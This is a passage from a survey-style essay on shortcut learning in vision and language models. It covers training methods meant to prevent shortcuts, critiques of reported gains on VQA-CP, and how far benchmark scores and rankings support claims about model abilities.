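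Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that removing all such correlations would be undesirable even if it were possible. People rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model that never learned them would be worse at understanding language. This argument applies better to training data than to tests, which needn't reward such knowledge. They still accept that filtering removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise.

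## Training methods meant to prevent shortcuts

Filtering can't guarantee that a dataset has no shortcuts, so researchers have also tried to train models not to rely on them. Nearly all of these methods require someone to specify the shortcut first. Visual question answering suits this work because its main shortcut, answering from the question alone, is easy to specify and to reproduce with a simple model.

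### Letting another model take the shortcut

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train two models. The bias-only model gets just the part of the input that supports the shortcut, which for visual question answering is the question's opening words. The main model gets the whole input. It trains as part of an ensemble with the finished bias-only model, and the loss depends on their combined answer:

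p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a),

where p(a) is the main model's probability for answer *a*, b(a) is the bias-only model's, and ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model and test the main model by itself.

Suppose the training set has 100 questions with the same opening words, and the answer to 87 of them is "yes". The bias-only model gives "yes" a probability of 87%. The main model hasn't learned anything yet and gives it 50%, so the combined probability is

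0.5 × 0.87 / (0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.13) = 0.87.

With cross-entropy loss, each example pushes up the score of its right answer by 1 minus the probability that answer already has. In ordinary training, only the main model's 50% counts, so every push is 0.5. In the ensemble, the combined probability counts:

| Right answer | Questions | Each push, ordinary | Total, ordinary | Each push, ensemble | Total, ensemble |
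|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 87 | 0.50 | 43.5 | 0.13 | 11.3 |
| No | 13 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 0.87 | 11.3 |

In ordinary training, the total push towards "yes" exceeds the total push towards "no" by 37, so the model learns to say "yes" to this kind of question. In the ensemble, the two totals cancel out, so the question's wording doesn't push the main model towards either answer. The main model can still learn from the image, because both totals strengthen a visual feature that separates the "yes" pictures from the "no" pictures.

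An ordinary model would also reach 87% after a while, and the examples' pushes on it would then balance in the same way. But ordinary training leaves the habit in the model that people go on to use, whereas the ensemble leaves it in a model they discard. The drawback of the ensemble is that the 87 "yes" examples push about a quarter as hard as they did at the start of ordinary training. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively reduces the amount of training data.

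Multiplying the main model's probabilities by the bias-only model's is justified only if the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the right answer is known. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when they are not by adding two marker words to MultiNLI's hypotheses. The first usually indicated the correct label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. When the first marker was random, the main model gave the label it indicated an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%. The main model had learned to cancel out the bias-only model's mistakes, and it kept doing so in the test, when the bias-only model was no longer used.

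They therefore let the main model learn how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a)^g,

where *g* is never negative. When *g* is 1, this is the simple product, and when *g* is 0, the bias-only model has no effect. This "learned mixin" avoided the overcorrection, but it left the model free to set *g* close to 0 and learn the shortcut itself, which sometimes happened. An extra penalty discourages that.

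On VQA-CP v2, where the common answers differ between training and testing, ordinary training scored 39.18% and the simple product scored 39.93%. The learned mixin scored 48.69%, or 52.05% with the penalty, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the penalty's strength using the test set.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, train a question-only branch at the same time as the main model. For each answer the branch produces a number *m*, which a function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The main model's score for the answer is then multiplied by the result:

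masked score(a) = score(a) × σ(m(a)).

In their example, the question is about the colour of a banana. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss (using natural logarithms) falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. Training therefore gives more weight to examples with unusual bananas and less to those with ordinary ones.

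RUBi raised its baseline model's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%. All of the gain came from yes/no questions (42.85% to 68.65%) and number questions (12.81% to 20.28%). Accuracy on the remaining questions barely changed (43.20% to 43.18%).

### Training for the worst-off group

A different approach keeps a single model and changes which examples determine its loss, which is ordinarily the average over all of them.

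Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training examples into groups and minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*).

The Waterbirds dataset was made to test training with a group loss, which gives the most weight to the group of images on which the model does worst. It consists of photographed birds placed on backgrounds from another collection, and its groups are the four combinations of bird (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would still have a training accuracy of 98.8%. Under the group loss, those 56 images would dominate training until the model did better on them.

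The new loss was not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training image, memorising the 56 exceptions, and so reduce both the average loss and the worst-group loss to zero. With standard settings on CelebA's blond-hair task, models trained with either loss scored 41.1% on the worst group of test images.

Sagawa and colleagues got much better results by preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They either stopped training early or used a penalty on large weights that, for Waterbirds, was 10,000 times its usual strength. These are the test accuracies on Waterbirds:

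| Settings | Average loss: all images | Average loss: worst group | Group loss: all images | Group loss: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

A network that can't fit all its training data has to make some mistakes. When it is trained to minimise the average loss, it makes them in the smallest group, where they add least to the average. That is why the same restrictions that helped with the group loss did severe harm without it.

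The method also worked on text. Sagawa and colleagues grouped MultiNLI's examples by their label and by whether they contained a negation word such as "never". With early stopping, the group loss raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. A stronger penalty on weights didn't help BERT.

Last-layer retraining, proposed by Kirichenko and colleagues in 2022, changes much less of the network. An image classifier's earlier layers turn a picture *x* into a list of features, h(x), and its last layer multiplies these by a table of weights *W* to get a score for each class. The method leaves the earlier layers as ordinary training left them and learns new weights for the last one:

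minimise over *W* the average loss of *W* h(x) on balanced data,

where "balanced" means that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, for example because every group is equally large. This is cheap, but it can work only if ordinary training has left the intended feature somewhere in h(x). The digits-and-vehicles experiment gives some reason for hope, since those networks seem to have carried information about the vehicle even though their answers depended on the digit.

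Both methods need someone to label the groups in at least part of the data. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), such information is fundamentally necessary, because two explanations of how the data arose can fit the same training set but imply that different features will stay reliable. In the stars-and-moons images, for example, shape and location fit the training data equally well.

### Separating what is seen from what is plausible

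Agrawal and colleagues, who made VQA-CP, also tried to prevent the shortcut through the design of the network. A question such as "What color is the dog?" indicates both where to look (at the dog) and what sort of answer to give (a colour). They suspected that ordinary models mix these up and learn that a plausible colour is the right one. Their model, GVQA (for "grounded" visual question answering), handles the two separately:

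answer scores = F(c(V, Q′) + t(Q)).

Here V is the image, Q is the question and Q′ is the question without its opening words. *c* finds the relevant region of the image and lists what it recognises there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Because *c* doesn't receive the opening words, it has less opportunity to learn which answers usually follow them. *t* doesn't receive the image and predicts only the type of answer, choosing from 50 groups of related words. F is a small network that combines the two outputs. When *t* predicts a colour, F should choose "black" because it is the only colour on the list.

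Yes/no questions are handled differently. For "Is the cone green?", a program extracts the word "green", and the network checks whether the image part has recognised anything green.

GVQA was based on an attention model called SAN. GVQA scored 39.23% on VQA-CP v1, compared with 26.88% for SAN, and 31.30% on v2, compared with 24.96%. On the ordinary versions of VQA, where the priors help, it scored lower than SAN by 4.74 points on v1 and 3.78 on v2.

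The researchers replaced parts of GVQA to find out which ones mattered. When they used an ordinary text network to extract the word to check, accuracy on VQA-CP v1 fell to 27.28%, about the same as SAN's. When they used one to predict the answer type, accuracy hardly changed (39.40%). Giving the image part the full question lowered accuracy to 33.55%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the special treatment of yes/no questions, on which GVQA beat SAN by 29 points. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, it was ahead by only 0.16 points, so there is little evidence that separating colours seen from colours expected helped a model name colours.

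### What the gains on VQA-CP came from

RUBi and GVQA work quite differently, yet both gained mainly on yes/no questions. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. Answers that are common in VQA-CP's training set are rare in its test set, so a method can score well just by reversing the answer frequencies it learned.

They demonstrated this with a program that uses neither the image nor anything in the question beyond its opening words. It counts the training answers for each opening and then picks an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to 1 divided by the count. If 80% of the training answers were "yes" and 20% "no", the program would say "no" 80% of the time. The researchers compared it with an ordinary attention model and two modified versions of that model. In one, they always ruled out the model's favourite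 answer. In the other, they added training examples that paired questions with random images and lowered the score of the right answer on them, with a weight λ that set how much these examples counted. The last column gives accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's own training set:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
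| Random answers, reversed | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 |
| Favourite answer ruled out | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.28 |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 |

The reversed random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, where the best of those methods scored 72.78% and 31.12%, respectively. So a high score on these questions is not evidence that a model has used the picture.

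Developers could easily miss this because they usually checked performance on familiar data by retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and there is less imbalance to reverse. With λ = 12, the random-image method lowered the score on the held-out questions by 10.5 points, but by only 2.7 points when Teney and colleagues retrained the model on VQA v2. They recommend testing the same model on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and concentrating on the "other" questions, where random answers are almost never correct.

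By that standard, some real improvement may remain. With λ = 5, accuracy rose by 2 points on the "other" questions and fell by 2.3 points on their held-out counterparts, which Teney and colleagues read as a sign of somewhat better generalisation. The penalised version of Clark and colleagues' learned mixin scored 46.97% on the "other" questions. Different researchers had got 43.95% and 46.05% from ordinary training of the same kind of network, so its gain is about one to three points.

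Knowledge of the test also helped Clark and colleagues outside VQA, where their results don't depend on a reversal of answers. One test added misleading sentences to reading passages. Their method gained 5.8 points on this test with a general bias-only model and 9.3 with one they had adapted to how the misleading sentences were written. The adapted version lost 4.7 points on ordinary passages.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined HINT and SCR, two methods that seem less open to shortcuts. They use people's attention maps or written explanations to identify the parts of an image that matter for a question, then train the model to rely more on those parts when it answers. Both had raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points, apparently because the models were using the relevant parts of the image.

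The researchers repeated the training with the wrong regions. Starting from a model that scored 40.1%, HINT reached 48.2% with the regions people had marked, 48.0% with the regions they had not marked, and 48.1% with random regions. SCR scored about 49% with all three. For both methods, the different versions were right or wrong on the same questions roughly nine times in ten.

If any region works, something other than the regions must explain the gain. Shrestha and colleagues noticed that HINT and SCR also lowered accuracy on the training set, from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. They proposed that the extra training simply made the models forget the usual answers. To test this, they added a term to the loss that treats every answer as wrong:

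loss = loss(answers, right answers) + loss(answers, no right answer).

Applying this method to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9%. The method did as well as HINT, although it contains no information about images.

When they answered correctly, models trained on the regions people had marked relied on a relevant region slightly more often than models trained on other regions did. Even so, only 30% of HINT's right answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions. The human markings did not measurably improve the models' accuracy.

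### Suppressing one cue and strengthening another

VQA-CP and Waterbirds each test for one known shortcut, but a real photograph may offer several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both cues are right in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the images, exactly one is wrong in 9.5%, and both are wrong in only 0.25%.

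This design can reveal when a model has exchanged one shortcut for another, because Li and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. The usual measure, accuracy on the worst group, would mostly reflect the images where both cues are misleading. They report that many methods designed to prevent shortcuts, including some that use labels for the shortcuts, reduced reliance on one cue but increased it on the other.

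They also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they came from carton manufacturers' websites. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have it. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

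Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues made to reduce reliance on texture, compared with 40 points for a ResNet-50 with standard training. This fits the idea that suppressing texture strengthens other cues, but it is weak evidence. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the 12-point difference is six photographs. The watermark also lowered overall accuracy less for the network trained on repainted images (17.3 points against 26.7).

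Larger training collections reduced the effect without removing it. CLIP models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, and Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in one of those collections too.

Their own remedy alters each suspected cue during training, for instance by adding watermarks at random. It needs a list of the shortcuts but no labels for individual images. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that any such list covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that the usual evaluation confirms only that a model avoids the known shortcut. The survey also notes that researchers rarely compare their methods with similar ones developed under other names.

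### Rewards that require the image

Two studies from October 2026 examined shortcut learning in current vision-language models. Ye and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers often use it to improve these models' reasoning, and a higher benchmark score afterwards looks like evidence of better vision.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and tested it on new problems with their diagrams. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 41.3%. When they replaced every training diagram with a plain grey picture, accuracy on the same test still rose by 12.5 points, 52% of the usual gain. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, training with grey pictures produced 78% of the usual gain, with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%.

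Training with grey pictures did more than teach the smaller model to present its answers properly, because about half of the gain also appeared on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. The model hadn't learned to do without diagrams either, since no version gained more than 5 points when the researchers removed them from the test. It evidently got better at solving problems with the help of a diagram, and much of that improvement didn't come from training on diagrams.

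Longer training could damage the model's vision. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on real diagrams for 400 steps, four times as long, and also trained the part that processes images. In two runs, its score on Geometry3K rose to about 44% and 45%. But on a separate test of finding a named point in a plot and reading its position, the share of complementary pairs it got right fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

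They then designed tasks that a model can't solve without the image. Each shows labelled points on a coordinate grid with a question such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it. Many plots come in pairs that differ in the position of one point, which changes the answer. Without the images, the original 7-billion-parameter model earned the reward for a correct answer only 0.3% of the time.

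Such tasks also mustn't be too hard. The training method compares five attempts at the same question with each other, so it learns from correctness only when some attempts succeed and others fail. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of that is

1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵.

This is 94% when *p* is one half, but only 23% when *p* is 5%.

Training on plots with 8 or 12 points raised the model's accuracy at finding the target in plots with 20 points from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey pictures instead produced almost no improvement. The model also learned less from the real plots when they came with captions that contained the answers. After 30 training steps with these captions, it earned nearly all of the available reward, but its accuracy at finding the target had risen by only 12 percentage points, compared with 32 when it trained on the plots alone.

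The experiment is convincing, but only for coordinate plots. The model also improved on a test of finding named points that predated the new tasks, but scores on tasks in other visual formats changed by 5 points at most. Training for 30 steps on the new tasks alone also lowered accuracy on a set of ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A mixture with one third new tasks avoided this drop (51.9%) and still gave more than 80% of the gain in target-finding.

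### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to recognise when a question can't be answered from the image. Ordinary training data always pairs a question with a suitable image, so the loss never depends on what a model does with an unsuitable one. This problem is separate from the fact that ignoring the image increases the loss only slightly.

Their method, TIDE, shows each training question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field (say, another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. The model should answer with the right image and decline with the other three. The loss is the average over the four:

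¼ [loss(right answer, right image) + Σ loss(declining, unsuitable image)],

where the sum covers the three unsuitable images.

An earlier training stage teaches the part of the model that passes on image information to distinguish the right image from wrong ones. The researchers prove that a related objective rules out models that ignore the image, but the proof doesn't cover the objective they used. When they tried the objective from the proof, the models still answered questions about unsuitable images nearly as often as before.

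Researchers trained ten models, some more than once, producing 15 versions, and tested each on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models answered as if the image were suitable in 45.0% to 88.2% of the cases where it wasn't. After training, they did so in 2.9% to 18.1%. Another model judged the replies, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overcounted these failures, so the true rates are probably lower.

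The training also made the models decline some questions they should have answered. Here are the averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Answered with an image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Answered with a wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Wrongly declined with the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

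The rate of wrong refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, which differed only in random seed. One version of InternVL3-8B had the study's lowest rate of unsupported answers, 2.9%, but it also wrongly refused 44.3% of the time, and its accuracy with the right images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can shift the balance between unsupported answers and wrong refusals after training by making the words of a refusal more or less likely.

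The method worked because of the unsuitable images. On a smaller set of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsupported answers in 44.7% of cases before training. Training it only on questions with their right images raised this rate to 96.4%. Adding unanswerable questions about suitable images, to teach the model to decline, lowered the rate only to 77.3%. Training with all four kinds of image lowered it to 6.1%.

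Most of the remaining failures involve wrong images from the same field. A model can reject a blank picture, or a street scene offered as a biopsy, without examining it closely, but to reject the wrong patient's X-ray it has to compare the details with the question. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still failed to reject wrong images from the same field about a quarter of the time. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on the image, the trained model scored 56.7% and the original 56.2%, so learning when to decline did not measurably improve its use of images that do belong to the question.

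## What a benchmark score is evidence for

Several training methods raised scores on VQA-CP without making models rely more on the relevant parts of the picture. A high score is therefore evidence of an ability only under further assumptions. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence tests, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt their methods to machine learning. They write the inference as

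M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models, A for the additional assumptions and I for the conclusion. The symbol ∧ means "and".

Suppose a model scores 80% on a visual question answering benchmark, and someone concludes that it can answer questions about pictures by looking at them. The argument takes three steps:

1. The model would also score about 80% on new questions from the same source (generalisation).
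2. It would do about as well on other benchmarks for the same task (extrapolation).
3. It would do about as well at the task itself (conceptualisation).

Generalisation is safe if the test questions were not used to build the model, they are an i.i.d. sample, and there are enough of them. Extrapolation requires performance to hold up when the data, the questions or the scoring change. Conceptualisation requires the benchmark to capture what matters about the task, and its scoring to reward doing the task well.

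A shortcut doesn't affect generalisation, because it works just as well on new questions from the same source, but it usually makes extrapolation fail. For example, the question-only model that scored 48.21% on VQA v1 scored 41.40% on the better-balanced VQA v2. If every available dataset contains the same cue, as may happen with chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, extrapolation succeeds too. The argument then fails only at conceptualisation, because it wrongly assumes that a model needs the ability to get the score.

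The scoring rule can also stop a score from reflecting how well a model does the task. ImageNet's main competition gave a model full marks for a photograph if any of its five guesses matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks. A model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would score nothing, even if the photograph showed the dog sitting in a street.

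### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or reading comprehension. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and the results should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

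A model can score well on two tests because the same shortcut works on both. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI in much the same way, so some of the agreement between scores on the two datasets could come from the writers' shared habits. Agreement between tests made in different ways is better evidence that a model has the intended ability.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark, which 29 experts then reviewed. These are some of the results:

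| What the articles did | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2 |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compared the benchmark with others on similar abilities | 35.2 |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4 |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0 |

Of the definitions that articles gave, 47.8% were contested. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' needs better. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, since agreement between two experts reviewing the same article averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

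Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but less clearly valid for measuring "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They recommend measuring how much each skill contributes. A narrower claim needs less support, so GSM8K scores may still be good evidence about school maths even if they can't be shown to measure reasoning in general.

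### Morgan's Canon

In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one could fairly explain its behavior. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule, known as Morgan's Canon, to machine learning. They advise never attributing to high-level abilities what "can be adequately explained by shortcut learning". They reason that people struggle to imagine solving a difficult task in any way but their own, and so tend to assume that a model with human-like scores uses a human-like method.

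Under Morgan's canon, a model shouldn't be credited with a higher ability when a simpler one explains its score. This applies to BERT's 77% on the argument benchmark. BERT did nearly as well when it saw only the warrants, so there was little reason to credit it with understanding arguments.

Careless use of the canon would lead to the wrong conclusion about RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone, which might suggest that a shortcut explained most of its score. But it still scored about 73% on the examples with rewritten premises, where a model that kept giving the original labels would have scored zero. This is why the word "adequately" matters. A shortcut that could produce most of a score doesn't explain the rest, and the model may not use it even for the part it could produce.

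It is also unclear how many shortcuts an explanation can include before it is no longer simpler than saying the model has the intended ability. Dancette and colleagues found about 1.12 million rules in VQA v2, which together scored 42%, while UpDown scored 64%. Someone could add rules until the list matched UpDown's score, but a list that long would hardly be a simpler explanation than some ability to recognise objects.

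The canon is best used to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model has an ability. They should first rule out the known shortcuts. The canon doesn't establish that the ability is missing, and Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly that networks may acquire high-level abilities.

### Reading too much into failure

A model can also have an ability that a test fails to reveal. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. When psychologists showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, which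 suggests that they expected unsupported things to fall.

This distinction could be used to excuse any failure, so researchers have to remove the suspected obstacle and repeat the test. A chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent it from speaking English, for example, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the ability itself.

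To compare machines with people fairly, Firestone recommends giving machines the same limitations as people, giving people the same limitations as machines, or adapting the task to suit each. An image classifier, for instance, may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can answer freely. Answer formats cause similar problems for language models. GLM-5.2's low score on tasks with several images, for example, reflects a failure to answer in the required form and possibly also a failure to see.

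People's scores can be overestimated too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, the sentences in the HANS test look easy, but online workers got only 76% of them right, so a model that scored 76% would be doing about as well as they did.

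In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) objects to researchers citing the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test. The best model they studied fell from 81 to 39 out of 100, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. By 2019, a newer model, XLNet, fell only from 89 to 69, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a limitation of current systems.

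In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect remained in the fitted trend. Another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were capability failures, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Some of this improvement might come from developers training models on well-known failures, which repeating the same tests can't rule out, but an old failure is still weak evidence about a new model.

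Bowman also warns about tests made only of examples that a particular model gets wrong. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test built from them, and similar models will also do badly. Their scores reflect how the test was assembled more than what the models can do. Filtered benchmarks have a milder version of this problem, and B-Clean changed the ranking of some models.

### When using a prior is sound

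People expect bananas to be yellow, and a model may too. Whether this expectation is a fault depends on what the model does when the picture shows a banana of another color.

Suppose 95% of bananas in a collection are yellow and 5% are green. A sensible observer combines this prior with the picture:

odds of green = (5/95) × (how many times likelier the picture is if the banana is green).

If the picture is clear and 1,000 times more likely if the banana is green than if it is yellow, the odds favor green by about 53 to 1, so the observer answers "green" with 98% confidence. If the picture is dark and only twice as likely if the banana is green, the odds still favor yellow by about 9.5 to 1, so the observer should answer "yellow". A model that ignores the picture answers "yellow" both times, because it uses the same prior knowledge as the observer but doesn't combine it with evidence from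 the picture.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar difference in object recognition. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but their accuracy falls much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. Expecting to see cows on grass is reasonable if one can still recognise a cow on a beach.

Unlike the tennis prior in VQA v1, the banana prior holds outside the dataset. But even accurate knowledge can make a score misleading. If a patient's symptoms are often enough to infer the diagnosis, a model that relies on them may be useful, but its correct answers aren't evidence that it can read the X-ray.

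A feature that people can't see may also carry real information. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that image networks use fine patterns that are almost invisible to people but predict the label well. Tiny changes to these patterns can make a network misclassify a photograph that looks unchanged to a person. Geirhos and colleagues interpret such failures as at least partly a result of shortcut learning. They also note that in medicine people may want a model to do better than humans, which might require using information that humans miss.

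A feature isn't a shortcut just because people can't see it. A radiologist may be unable to see either a faint sign of disease or a faint trace of the scanner, but only the sign of disease should remain useful at another hospital. Because the two are hard to tell apart by looking at what the network uses, it is more important to test the network on data from other hospitals and scanners.

### Rankings and absolute scores

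Shortcuts may inflate every model's score and still leave the better models ahead. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model can answer with the intended ability, and *g* the share of the remaining questions that it gets right by shortcuts or luck. Then

score = a + (1 − a) × g.

If *g* is 50% for every model, a model with an *a* of 40% scores 70% and one with an *a* of 50% scores 75%. Both scores are higher than *a*, but they rank the models correctly. If the weaker model is better at using shortcuts, with a *g* of 70%, it scores 82% and ranks above the stronger one.

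Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific result of benchmarks. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he points out that accuracy rarely carries over from one dataset to another, but the ranking of models often does. His best evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking barely changed. In one version of the new test, none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place.

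Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but designed to differ from it as much as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much stronger evidence of which model is better than of how accurate a model will be on other data.

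*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives a condition under which two models must rank in the same order on a benchmark and on the target task. Suppose question difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and the performance gap between the models changes by at most *L* times any change in difficulty. Let *W* be the smallest average shift in the benchmark's difficulties that would make them match the target task's. The models' overall gap on the benchmark can then differ from their gap on the target by at most *L* × *W*. If *L* is 0.5 and *W* is 0.1, this is 5 points, so a model that leads by 8 points on the target must also lead on the benchmark, while a 3-point lead could be reversed.

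The theorem assumes that Δ is the same function on the benchmark and elsewhere, so that only the mix of difficulties changes. A shortcut can violate this assumption. If one model uses a cue that exists only in the benchmark, its advantage over the other model there will differ from its advantage on equally difficult questions elsewhere.

Hardt acknowledges that rankings have become less reliable with large language models, because developers train them on different and often undisclosed data. A model trained on a type of question may outscore a better model that wasn't. The 2025 position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* accepts Hardt's case for benchmarks, but only for models trained on the same data.

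Giving every model the same practice before the test can make rankings more consistent across benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did this using reinforcement learning without a separate training set. The models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of maths problems, agreed much more closely after the practice than before.

When a leaderboard averages each model's rank across tasks, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Someone then adds two models that do worse than both on the tasks A won, but finish between B and A on the task B won. A's average rank worsens to 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports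 that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order at the top.

Recent comparisons of rankings give mixed results:

- *K-Bench* (2026) had three language models judge 1,602 attempts at scientific tasks. They put the attempts in nearly the same order but disagreed about the level. Two judges found that two of the nine models tested reached a score of 8, and the third found that none did.
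- *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared eight coding systems that appeared on two leaderboards. The leaderboards disagreed about which system was better in 9 of the 28 possible pairs. Using a similar scoring rule for both reduced this to 6.
- *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that models typically moved by six or seven places between commonsense benchmarks and the practical tasks those benchmarks might help predict.
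- *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe responses. The models in the middle moved most when the benchmark or scoring changed, and one of them moved across nine places.

Large differences between models trained in similar ways are therefore the safest to trust. But even a stable ranking could reflect shortcuts if the datasets all contain the same cue and some models use it better than others.

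What a benchmark score needs to show depends on the decision it informs. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes using a benchmark as a compass, to find out whether a change improved a model, from using it as a certificate that the model is good enough. A developer choosing between two designs may need to know only which is better. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often it will be wrong, which a leaderboard rank doesn't show.

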